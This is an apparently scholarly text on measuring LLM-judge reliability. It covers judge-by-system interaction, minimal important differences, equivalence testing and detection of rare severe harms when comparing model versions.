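### How large the interaction is

Anand made the largest measurement of the interaction in pointwise scores, using 42 systems made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored the systems' responses three times on a scale of 0 to 5. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set Anand selected to separate strong systems from weak ones. For one judge scoring 30 items once, the MDD ranged from 0.58 points on AlpacaEval 2 to 1.24 on the selected set.

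The MT-Bench variances show where the error comes from. Anand reports 0.286 for system-by-item and 0.267 for the three-way term. The other two values below follow from Anand's published reliability and MDD.

| Source of error, with one judge and one run | Variance | Contribution with 30 items | Contribution with 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-by-item | 0.286 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| System-by-judge | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
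| System-by-item-by-judge | 0.267 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Rescoring the same response | about 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| Total error variance | | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| MDD | | 0.63 points | 0.49 points |

The system-by-judge variance is about a tenth as large as the system-by-item variance, so it is hard to notice in single scores. But with 400 items, it makes up about 95% of the error in the average. Using thirteen times as many items lowers the MDD by less than a quarter.

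Anand also tested the usual way to get an interval, which is to resample only the items. The resulting error bars were 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow for a claim about judges in general.

The same arithmetic limits reliability. For systems' averages, reliability is $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\delta^2)$. With one judge and unlimited items it can rise no higher than:

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

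On MT-Bench this ceiling is 0.044/(0.044 + 0.029), or 0.60. Researchers often ask for 0.8, so one judge could never be enough on this benchmark. Anand calculates that reaching 0.8 would take 25 judges with 30 items.

But this result depends heavily on which judges Anand included. The *judge universe* is the set of judges to which a result is meant to generalize, and Anand's nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge from a different provider. Few developers would choose such a panel. Anand therefore treats the six current models as the main result:

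| Item set | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine → six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 → 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 → 3 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 → 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 → 1 |

The data don't settle Anand's claim that a single current judge still cannot reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, because the interval around 0.798 runs from 0.68 to 0.87. The floor under the MDD matters more to the developer than whether the ceiling passes 0.8. If the variance between systems is about the same for the six judges as for the nine, the floor on MT-Bench falls from 0.47 to roughly 0.29 points, which is still almost three times the developer's 0.1.

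These figures come from one general-purpose rubric, and Anand found much less interaction when judges chose between two responses instead of scoring each one. Even then, the choice of judge can matter. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, kept two models' responses to 500 prompts fixed and changed only the judge. Rerunning GPT-4.1 unchanged moved the overall result by about one point out of 100. Switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved it by 0.18 points, while switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved it by 3.97. A developer who had tried only Gemini would have concluded that the choice of judge made no difference.

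### Disagreement about safety

The closest equivalent for safety scores is Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether models give unsafe responses in areas such as self-harm and violent crime. Messing took responses from four models to 36 prompts and had three judges label each one safe or unsafe. About 94% were safe, and most of the judges' disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a refusal went far enough.

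Differences in the judges' severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated rate of safe responses. Disagreement over particular responses, which Messing calls item-by-judge, added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. So about 73% of the variance involved the judges, and that share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out. Scoring every response with three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

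The 43.8% applies to a claim such as "94% of this model's responses are safe", because a more severe judge would give a lower figure. But when the same judge scores two versions, constant severity cancels out of the difference between their scores. Messing acknowledges that the analysis doesn't separate the system-by-judge interaction. In that analysis, an "item" is a prompt together with one model's response, so a judge's bias against one model would be mixed into the 16.7%. The results therefore show that judges disagree a great deal about safety, but not how much error remains in a difference between two systems.

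The judge's severity could still affect that difference, because safety scores are so close to their maximum. Suppose retraining halves the number of borderline responses. A strict judge that failed 10% of the old version's responses might fail 5% of the new version's, while a lenient judge that failed 2% might now fail 1%. The measured gain would be five percentage points with the strict judge and one with the lenient judge, even though each applies the same standard to both versions. The same effect could occur with averages like the developer's 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5.

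### Spreading several judges over the prompts

Using five judges on every response costs five times as much as using one. Zhu and colleagues propose a cheaper method, CyclicJudge, which shuffles the prompts and then assigns the judges in rotation. With five judges and 400 prompts, each judge scores 80 prompts, and the total stays at 400 judge calls per version. When two versions are compared, the same judge should score both responses to a prompt so that the judge's severity cancels out. Each judge's bias toward one version then affects only a fifth of the prompts. The system-by-judge variance in the average falls to a fifth of what it would be with one judge, the same reduction as if all five judges scored everything.

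Zhu and colleagues compared the rotation with other ways of spending five judge calls per question on MT-Bench. Below, n is the number of questions, $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance between repeated responses to a question, $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance of the judges' offsets for a system, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the remaining noise. The formulas omit differences between questions, which are the same for every method. The last column gives the share of 5,000 simulated evaluations in which the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's.

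| Use of five judge calls per question | Variance of a system's average | Wrong model on top |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores five responses | $\sigma_J^2 + (\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2)/5n$ | 51% |
| A random judge scores each of five responses | $(\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_J^2 + \sigma_E^2)/5n$ | 33% |
| Five judges score one response | $(5\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2)/5n$ | 27% |
| Five judges take turns over five responses | $(\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2)/5n$ | 20% |

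With a single judge, the number of questions has no effect on $\sigma_J^2$. The rotation removes it because the five judges' offsets sum to zero by definition. That definition is also the main limitation, because the method recovers only the average of these five judges, including any bias they all share. The rotation also cancels only each judge's average offset for a system. Variation in that offset from prompt to prompt remains as noise, though more prompts reduce it.

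Judges share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled items with known answers, and their mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and to only 2.9 on a set of safety preferences. These results seem to contradict the formula, which divides the interaction by the full number of judges, but when Anand tested that division by averaging judges in groups of two and three, the interaction shrank almost exactly as predicted.

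The two findings are compatible because they measure error against different references. Anand measures how far a judge is from the average judge, and these deviations cancel out. The other two papers measure how far judges are from the right answer, which includes mistakes that nearly every judge makes. An MDD that counts the judge therefore shows whether other judges would find the same difference, but those judges could all be wrong. On a set of summaries that experts had rated, Anand went from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

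### When the claim concerns one fixed judge

A developer might reply that the judge is part of the test, and that other judges' scores don't matter because the same judge will score every future version. Generalizability theory allows for this. It treats judges as a *random facet* if evaluators want to generalize beyond the judges they used, and as a *fixed facet* if they don't. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang, 2025) explains that the interaction with a fixed facet counts as part of the true score instead of as error. If this judge gives the new version higher scores because of its style, the increase is therefore a real improvement by this judge's standard.

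With the MT-Bench variances above and 400 items, the MDD is 0.49 points for a claim about judges in general, but only 0.11 for a claim about the one judge. The 0.11 is close to the 0.12 the developer got from the error bar on the average, because that error bar implicitly treats the judge as fixed.

Much of the disagreement between the two views is therefore about what the developer is claiming. In a simulated example of essay-style ratings in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) shows that treating the three judges as fixed raises reliability from 0.93 to 0.98, but accepts the higher figure only for the claim about what that panel of models judges. Messing is less consistent, treating judges as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately but using intervals that still allow for new judges. Those 95% intervals therefore contain the right value 99–100% of the time when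 the target is the average of a fixed panel.

During development, a developer can sensibly track a result like "the new version scores 0.1 lower with this judge", and the interaction between judge and version isn't an error in that claim. "The new version is less helpful" is a broader claim about helpfulness to users. If another reasonable judge would reverse the result, the developer has little ground for the broader claim.

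A fixed judge also becomes less informative when developers select versions by its scores, because they will partly be choosing the version it happens to overrate. Messing estimated the effect for a developer who tries 27 versions on Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best result. If one judge with one wording replaced the human voters, selection alone would add about 41 points to the model's Elo rating, the site's measure of strength. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce this to about 7 points.

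The one good reason to give a single judge more weight than the others is evidence that it agrees better with people. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) examined 23 pairs of systems for which human votes clearly favoured one side. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the same side as the voters in 22 of the 23. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant result in only 14 pairs and was right in 7. Adding Luna to the judge universe would increase the measured interaction, but it would not make Haiku's verdicts any worse. Haiku and Flash-Lite made the same single mistake, so using both gained nothing over using either alone. But about a hundred human votes were enough to detect these differences, and a judge that agrees with people about them may still be wrong about a difference of a tenth of a point.

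### When the systems are two versions of one model

Anand's interaction comes from 14 models released over about two years. Judges probably disagree much more when comparing an old, weak model with a current one than when comparing an assistant with its own retrained version. If so, an MDD of 0.49 is far too high for the developer.

The scores that Zhu and colleagues published support this objection. Across all five models, they imply an interaction with a standard deviation of about 0.57 points on the 1–10 scale. Among the three strongest models, whose average scores are within 0.14 points of one another, it falls to about 0.21. Most of the difference comes from Qwen 2.5 7B, a much weaker model that the GPT and Claude judges marked down heavily but Qwen itself rated joint first. Still, an interaction of 0.21 gives a single judge a floor of 0.57 points on that scale, or about 0.32 on a scale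 of 0 to 5. The three strongest models also come from different companies, so the interaction could be even smaller for two versions of one assistant.

A judge's errors may not affect both versions of a model equally. Retraining often changes things that judges differ on, such as length, tone and readiness to refuse, and a small difference in how a judge treats the two versions can reverse a result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a change raises the share of acceptable responses from 63% to 65%. The judge's mistakes on both versions shrink the measured gain from 2 points to 1.7. If the judge also wrongly fails an extra 3% of the new version's acceptable responses, perhaps because they look unfamiliar, that lowers the new version's score by 1.95 points and turns the measured gain into a loss of a quarter of a point.

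A null comparison alone cannot settle this. Anand sampled some systems more than once, compared samples from the same system, and found a false-positive rate of only 2.5%. But both samples in each comparison have the same style, as in Kaplan's null comparisons, so the interaction is zero and the low rate confirms only the rest of the noise estimate.

Measuring the interaction requires a crossed pilot, and Messing recommends using a broad set of plausible judges. The developer already has 800 responses, 400 from each version, and could have six judges score all of them. Each judge's scores then give a separate estimate of the change in helpfulness. If these estimates differ by no more than the judges' errors on individual responses would explain, the ordinary error bar on the average is good enough. If they differ by more, the excess is the interaction. As a check, the developer can sample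 the old version a second time and have the same six judges score those responses. Comparing the two samples from the old version should show no interaction.

The pilot cannot be very small. Suppose the interaction is 0.06 and each judge's error on a single response is 0.6. With 100 prompts, noise alone would make the judges' estimates differ by as much as the interaction does, and a pilot with six judges would detect the interaction only about a third of the time. With all 400 prompts, it would do so about 80% of the time.

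Even then, six judges and two versions give only a rough estimate of the interaction, whose true size could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. Anand's estimate is much more precise because it uses 42 systems, but most of those systems are nothing like a pair of neighbouring versions. A developer could gain some precision while still comparing similar versions by having the six judges score five successive versions of the same assistant, which would narrow the range to about 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate. If retraining keeps changing the assistant in similar ways, the result should also apply to the next version.

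## The case for asking what difference would matter

Suppose all six judges in the pilot score the new version about 0.1 points lower on helpfulness, and the developer has enough prompts to be sure of the figure. The developer still doesn't know whether any user would notice. People who take the third view therefore compare this drop with the *minimal important difference* (MID), the smallest difference that would matter to the people affected.

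In the 1980s, many medical trials began to use questionnaires about symptoms and quality of life as main outcomes, but doctors had little sense of what a half-point change in score meant. Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989), in *Measurement of health status: Ascertaining the minimal clinically important difference*, compared changes in patients' scores with the patients' own ratings of how much they had changed. In three studies of people with chronic heart and lung disease, the smallest important change was about 0.5 points per question on a seven-point scale.

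Under their definition, patients must perceive the difference as beneficial, and it must be large enough to justify changing their treatment, leaving aside side effects and cost (quoted in Flood, Clarke and colleagues, 2025, *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*). For a developer, the closest equivalent to changing the treatment is shipping the other version.

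### Detectable and important are different things

The smallest detectable change depends on measurement noise, and the minimal important difference (MID) depends on what people care about, so either can be larger. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, by de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), treats them as separate points on the same scale. In a good questionnaire, the smallest detectable change is smaller than the MID.

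On many questionnaires, the smallest change that matters to patients is smaller than the measurement error in an individual patient's score. In *Estimating minimal important change of the National Institutes of Health research task force impact score*, an improvement of about 3 points on a pain score corresponded to patients saying they were much better. But one patient's score had to change by 6 to 14 points before measurement error could be ruled out.

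The developer could be in the same position. If users care about a half-point loss, the developer can use the judge's scores to confirm one in an average over 400 responses, but not in a single response, where the smallest detectable change is 1.66 points.

### Two rules that use only the spread of scores

Surveying patients is slow, so researchers have looked for an MID that they could calculate from the scores alone. One popular rule sets it at half a standard deviation (SD), and another at one standard error of measurement (SEM). The two rules agree when reliability is 0.75:

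$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - 0.75} = 0.5 \times \text{SD}$$

The developer's helpfulness scores have an SD of 1.2 and a reliability of 0.75, so both rules give an MID of 0.6.

Some evidence supports the half-SD rule. In a review of 38 medical studies, MIDs based on patients' own reports were mostly close to half an SD. The reviewers explained this by saying that people can distinguish only about seven levels of a sensation, and one step in seven is close to half an SD. De Vet and colleagues reply that this makes half an SD a threshold for noticing a difference rather than for caring about it.

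The rules can also change the MID when the test changes, even if users mind a worse answer just as much as before. If the developer adds more varied prompts and the SD rises from 1.2 to 1.8, the half-SD rule raises the MID from 0.6 to 0.9. If the developer has the judge score every response four times and averages the results, the SEM could fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the one-SEM rule would halve the MID.

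AI researchers use the same shortcut. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a small audio model with GPT-4o mini and counts differences of up to 0.25 on a five-point scale as unimportant. Its main defence of that margin is that it is stricter than half an SD, which would have been 0.44. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets its margin at 3 points out of 100, partly because that is about 0.2 SD. Both margins may be sensible, but the spread of the scores doesn't show whether people listening to the audio or reading the translations would agree that such differences are unimportant.

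### Asking the people affected

The alternative is an *importance anchor*, an outside judgment of whether a difference matters. Terwee, Peipert and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal important change (MIC)*, set out how to use one. Patients fill in the questionnaire before treatment and again afterwards. The second time, they also answer a *transition question*, such as "How much has your fatigue changed since treatment began?", with options from "much worse" to "much better". Researchers then have three main ways to turn the answers into a threshold:

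- **Mean change.** They average the score changes of everyone who answered "a little better". This is the simplest and commonest method, but it overshoots in principle, because the average member of that group has changed by more than the minimum needed to join it.
- **ROC cut-off.** They divide patients into improved and not improved, then try every possible cut-off on the score change. Each cut-off misses some improved patients and wrongly includes some who did not improve. The MID is the cut-off at which those two error rates have the smallest sum. (ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots these errors against each other.)
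- **Predictive modelling.** They use logistic regression to estimate the chance that a patient with a given score change reports improvement. The MID is the change at which that chance equals the overall share of improved patients. Terwee and colleagues prefer this method because it is more precise, and because researchers can correct it when the share of improved patients isn't close to half.

All three are useless if the anchor and the questionnaire measure different things. Terwee and colleagues therefore want a correlation of at least 0.30 between the score change and the anchor, and at least 100 patients. Even 0.30 may be too lenient. *Establishing minimally clinically important differences for the orthostatic hypotension questionnaire (OHQ)* rejected an anchor that correlated at 0.33 with a scale of daily activities, because patients who reported improvement on the anchor had worsened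 more on the scale than patients who reported no change.

The MID also depends heavily on the wording of the anchor. De Vet and colleagues compare two groups of studies. In those that counted "a little" or "somewhat" better as important, the MID was about one SEM. In studies of back, neck and leg problems, which generally required a moderate or larger improvement, it was 2.3 to 2.6 SEMs. For the developer, the MID would be 0.6 by the first standard and about 1.5 by the second. Statistics can't determine which answer on the anchor should count as important, so some researchers report a range of MIDs from several anchors.

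Minimal important differences (MIDs) are often estimated to a low standard. *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures related to female urinary incontinence* assessed 78 anchor-based MIDs and rated the credibility of every one as low. In 42 of them, the answer chosen on the anchor did not represent a small but important difference.

### An anchor study for judged helpfulness

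No one seems to have published an anchor-based MID for LLM-judged helpfulness or harmlessness. The closest work is on machine translation, where Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (*Navigating the Metrics Maze*, 2024) asked how far apart two systems' scores must be before people notice. For each of several automatic metrics, they related the score gap between two systems to how often the metric and human raters agreed on which was better. They found this relationship more stable across test set sizes than p-values, which shrink as a test set grows even if the gap stays the same.

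A small study of image editing shows the same pattern for individual outputs. In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026), 19 people made 970 choices between pairs of edited images. On the task of turning a light off, people preferred the image that scored better on one error measure 43% of the time when the scores were closest and 70% when they were furthest apart. The smallest gaps in that measure therefore did not predict which image people would prefer.

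The developer could run a similar study for helpfulness:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts from real use and collect two responses to each. Some pairs should be close in quality and others far apart, so that users see a difference in about half of them.
2. Have the judge score every response separately from 0 to 5, exactly as in the normal evaluation.
3. Show users the prompt and both responses in random order, without the scores or the names of the versions. Ask whether the responses are about the same, or whether one is slightly better or much better.
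4. Compare the users' answers with the difference between the judge's two scores.

Medicine has a precedent for judging pairs. *Assessing the minimal important difference in symptoms* had patients with the same lung disease compare themselves with one another, instead of with their memories of how they used to feel.

Here are invented results for 300 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response comes from a system the developer expects to be better. The judge's difference is that response's score minus the other's.

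| Judge's difference | Users: same or worse | Users: slightly better | Users: much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| 0 | 95 | 44 | 6 |
| +1 | 25 | 38 | 17 |
| +2 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 50 |

If the three columns of answers are coded as 0, 1 and 2, the answers have a correlation of 0.50 with the difference in the judge's scores, so the anchor is usable. The mean-change estimate is 0.50, the average difference among the "slightly better" pairs. For the ROC method, a cut-off of one point is better than two because its error rates have a lower sum. A one-point cut-off misses 40% of the better responses and wrongly includes 20% of the others, for a sum of 60%. With two points, the rates are 77% and 3%, for a sum of 80%. Logistic regression gives an MID of 0.40.

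The ROC estimate is higher mainly because this judge gives only whole-number scores, so a cut-off of "at least one point" could represent any threshold above 0 and up to 1. Averaging several scores for each response would allow finer steps.

An MID of about half a point would hold only for this judge and this scale. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an LLM judge and a human rater ranked pieces of code similarly, but the judge's gap between the original and improved code was 2.8 times as large as the human's. The exact ratio means little with only one human rater and 20 pairs. Still, a developer shouldn't borrow Jaeschke's half a point just because the scales look alike.

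The study would probably underestimate the MID, because users who see two responses side by side will notice differences they would miss in ordinary use, where they see only one. Users can also be wrong about what matters to them. Someone may rate a fluent answer about drug doses as slightly better without realising that the dose is wrong. For such prompts, the anchor should come from experts or from users who have had time to act on the advice.

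The smallest loss that matters may also differ in size from the smallest gain that matters. De Vet and colleagues describe studies in which it took a larger change in score for patients to feel worse than to feel better, and others in which the MID depended on the starting score. A fall from 5 to 4 may matter less to a user than a fall from 3 to 2, so the developer should estimate the MID at more than one level of quality.

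### One response or the whole average

Suppose the MID really is 0.5. The developer's average fall of 0.1 could still matter, even though it is only a fifth of that, because the study asked users about single responses. If 40 of the 400 responses each lost a full point and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.1 and one user in ten would get a noticeably worse answer.

Medical researchers mistake a small average effect for a trivial one often enough that methodologists warn against it. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* uses the example of paroxetine, an antidepressant whose average effect was less than half the minimal important difference (MID). Even so, about one extra patient in nine gained an important benefit. *Guidance for industry*, a 2006 draft from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends looking at the distribution of patients' responses when an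 average effect is small, since a modest fraction of patients may have changed a lot.

Guyatt, Osoba and colleagues describe avoiding the problem by finding the MID for individuals, then estimating the proportion of people who reach it. The developer can do the same with responses, but must allow for noise in the individual scores. Suppose scores fall by at least a point for 20% of responses and rise by at least a point for 10%. If scores for two samples from the old version differ by at least a point 10% of the time in each direction, noise could account for all the rises and about half the falls. The remaining falls, 10% of all responses, are a reasonable estimate of how many became noticeably worse.

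A developer can then convert a limit on that proportion into a limit on the average. If the developer will accept up to 5% of responses becoming worse by a point, the average can fall by up to 0.05. Video researchers use similar arithmetic. In *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?* by Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026), viewers gave a compressed video a 5 if they saw no difference from the original, and a 4 if they saw one that didn't annoy them. When a quarter of viewers notice the compression, the average should be 4.75, and the measured average was 4.79. The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because an average of 4.7 was compatible with two different levels of noticeable compression.

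The 5% limit is a decision about how much loss to tolerate, and the developer has to defend it as one. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* makes the same point about medical trials, where the smallest worthwhile effect depends on the treatment's cost and possible harm and isn't a statistical concept. A version that answers twice as fast could reasonably be allowed to lose more helpfulness than one with no other advantage.

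### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Once developers have a limit, they can use an *equivalence test* to check whether a shift is smaller than it. The test assumes that the difference is large enough to matter, and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because an evaluation with ten prompts would rarely find one.

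The usual version is called *two one-sided tests*. If δ is the true difference and Δ is the margin, the evaluator tries to reject both of these:

$$\delta \le -\Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta \ge +\Delta$$

Rejecting both null hypotheses at the 5% level leaves only values between −Δ and +Δ. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, this is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves out 5% on one side. The evaluator should choose and justify the margin before seeing the data.

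Kaplan, who measured whether speed-ups made a model's responses worse, used this test with a margin of ±0.3 on a scale of 1 to 7. The results include every kind of verdict:

| Comparison with the unmodified model | Average difference | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4-bit weights | +0.01 | −0.10 to +0.12 | Equivalent |
| Llama, strict speculative decoding | −0.14 | −0.27 to −0.01 | Equivalent |
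| Qwen, 4-bit weights, Chinese prompts only | −0.16 | −0.42 to +0.10 | Undetermined |
| Qwen, 3-bit weights | −0.70 | −0.85 to −0.55 | Worse |

The Llama result is both significantly below zero and equivalent, meaning the loss is probably real but almost certainly smaller than 0.3. The Chinese result is neither significant nor equivalent, because 40 prompts were too few to rule out a loss of more than 0.3. Kaplan's summary calls the 4-bit model indistinguishable from the original on Chinese, which readers could easily take as evidence of no important loss, but the test did not establish that.

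A technique can also pass on average while scoring worse for one group of users. Speculative decoding with a looser acceptance rule was equivalent overall on Qwen, with a difference of −0.02, but it scored 0.31 lower on Chinese prompts, with an interval from −0.58 to −0.04. Kaplan compared many combinations of technique and subject, so this drop could be chance, but a developer with many Chinese-speaking users would want to check.

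The weak point is the choice of ±0.3 as the margin. Kaplan fixed it before the main run, which is good practice, and gives as reasons that it was the resolution of the pilot studies and that it was smaller than any effect the judge had flagged as noticeable. The margin shows that the losses were too small for this judge to flag, but neither reason involves users, who might have set it higher or lower.

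On the developer's scale of 0 to 5, an equivalent margin would be ±0.25, or 5% of the range. With a standard error of 0.06, the 90% interval for the change in helpfulness runs from −0.20 to just below zero. This is within the margin, so the new version passes with this judge. For a claim about judges in general, if the system-by-judge interaction is 0.06 as before, the interval widens to between −0.27 and +0.07. The lower end is now outside the margin, so the new version fails.

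Smaller margins need many more prompts. For two versions with no true difference, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times \text{Var}(d)}{\Delta^2}$$

With the developer's variance of 1.44, that is about 200 prompts for a margin of ±0.25, 1,230 for ±0.1 and 4,900 for ±0.05.

### Margins chosen after the results

A margin means much less if the evaluator could have adjusted it to suit the results. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two wordings of the instructions. They measured how much less often a judge agreed with itself when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. They declared a loss of less than 0.02 not practically meaningful, but they report choosing that margin after seeing the first judge's results.

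They tested whether the loss was *larger* than 0.02, the opposite of an equivalence test. Rating the coherence of summaries (a loss of 0.181) and checking facts (0.057) passed, but choosing the preferred response (0.045) and the more relevant passage (0.034) did not. Going by their published averages and standard errors, all four tasks would have passed with a threshold of 0.01, and only coherence with 0.03. The coherence result holds at all three thresholds, but the claim that exactly two tasks show a meaningful loss depends on a threshold chosen partway through.

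A developer who wants to claim that a change is big enough to matter can use the same kind of test. The whole interval should lie beyond the MID, because an interval that only excludes zero may still include trivial effects. According to the 2006 draft guidance, this is the logical approach if the MID is the smallest meaningful effect, but researchers rarely take it and it would require much larger samples.

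Developers who have no defensible margin can report the smallest one their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this by adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured effect. For the developer, that gives 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.06, so the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.20. Readers can compare that bound with the size of loss they consider important. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar bounds but does not call them proof of equivalence, because no one decided in advance that effects of that size were unimportant.

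Small losses can also add up. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one could accept ten losses of 0.1 in a row and end up one point down without failing any test at ±0.25. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older version would catch this.

### Rare, severe harm

None of this works well for harmlessness. Suppose retraining makes the scores of 20 responses in 10,000 fall from 3 to 0 because the new version now gives usable instructions for serious violence. The average falls by 20 × 3/10,000, or 0.006. If the differences between versions have an SD of 1.2, that drop is half a standard error, so the evaluation would almost certainly miss it. The new version would also pass any equivalence test based on what users notice.

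Users are the wrong people to ask whether a change in harmlessness matters. Someone who wanted harmful instructions may well rate a new response that provides them as much better than the old one. The people who would be hurt never see the response, so they can't answer a transition question about it.

Averaging also lets improvements elsewhere cancel the harm. If 60 other responses become slightly more polite and rise from 4 to 5, average harmlessness doesn't change. A *severity-weighted* measure prevents this by making severe failures count far more than mild ones. A developer might assign no penalty points for a score of 3 or more, 1 for a score of 2, 10 for a score of 1, and 100 for a score of 0. The 20 failures then add 2,000 penalty points, which the 60 politer responses don't reduce. The weights are value judgments, so a panel that includes people other than the developer should choose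 them before the evaluation.

A simpler option is to count severe failures and limit how much their rate can increase. The developer can do this with a *non-inferiority test*, which is one side of an equivalence test, by trying to show that the new version's rate of severe failures exceeds the old version's by less than a margin Δ. The upper end of the 90% interval for the difference must be below Δ, but there is no lower limit because any fall in the failure rate is welcome.

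Counting severe failures also makes the harm easier to detect. If the old version had 10 severe failures in 10,000 responses and the new one has 30, the increase is about three standard errors. Those 20 additional failures were undetectable in the average score because their effect was small compared with the ordinary variation among the other 9,980 responses.

The main objection to strict limits is that testing them can take too many responses. Suppose both versions have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing that the rate hasn't risen by another 1 in 1,000. That takes about 12,400 responses from each version. With a margin of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 1.2 million. A developer who sets a margin too small to test with the responses available will nearly always get an inconclusive result.

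Choosing the prompts carefully can greatly reduce the number of responses needed. If all the severe failures come from 2% of prompts, such as requests about weapons, an overall failure rate of 0.1% is a rate of 5% among those prompts. The overall margin of 1 in 1,000 becomes 5 percentage points within that group, so about 240 responses per version are enough. Retraining could cause a new kind of failure in the other 98%, so the developer still needs a broad sample, though that sample can only rule out larger increases.

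The judge's mistakes matter much more here than in an average. A judge that wrongly gives a 0 to one safe response in 200 would produce about 50 false alarms in 10,000 responses, more than the number of real failures. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that one harsh judge still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark after its scores had been adjusted using 100 essays marked by people. The error rate for severe harm is probably lower, because many essays score close to a pass mark and few responses should score close to 0. It would still be worth having people read every response the judge scores 0, about 80 from the new version in this example. They should also read a random sample of the other responses to high-risk prompts, to look for failures the judge missed.

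## How much judges vary when the responses stay the same

A judge can give different scores to the same responses. To measure this variation, a developer can save one set of responses and score it again with the same judge, with reworded instructions, or with another model or a newer version of the same one, changing only one thing at a time. Rerunning the same judge unchanged is the easiest test and usually shows the least variation.

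### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge pairs of responses to 29 questions. Each judge compared every pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict on that question. The rate was 23.6% on the 15 least stable questions and 2.9% on the other 14. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both responses were good, so judges would probably contradict themselves less often when comparing a good response with a bad one. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two responses across trials, which may explain some of the disagreement.

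Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. This is the standard error of measurement (SEM) for repeated calls alone, and it gives a smallest detectable change of 1.66 points for a single response. Most of this noise cancels in an average. Over 400 prompts, it would move the difference between two versions' averages by more than 0.08 points only 5% of the time. Those 0.08 points equal about 0.05 on the developer's 0–5 scale, so randomness in the judge is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.1.

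The judges in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-scoring audit described earlier, were more consistent. Each of the twelve models scored the Brazilian essays three times, and one judge's scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000. For nine of the judges, a single score reached a reliability of 0.80, and the other three needed the average of two.

But the judges were consistently wrong, and in different directions. For the most severe judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, even the average of three marks was typically 243 points from the human mark. Because the repeats varied so little, averaging an unlimited number of them would reduce this only to about 242. Some of that gap may be error in the human marks, which came from essay-correction websites that don't document their raters. The audit also used four sets of English essays that two trained raters had marked.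 On three of them, even the best judge's error was larger than the typical gap between the raters.

Averaging repeated calls also does little when the calls share their errors. If the errors of k calls have a correlation of ρ, their average keeps this share of the error variance of a single call:

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had judges vote repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, to estimate ρ, the correlation between a judge's errors on repeated votes. For judges from the MiniMax family, ρ was about 0.7, so averaging five votes would still leave 76% of the error variance of a single vote. For Qwen3 judges, ρ was at least 0.94. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

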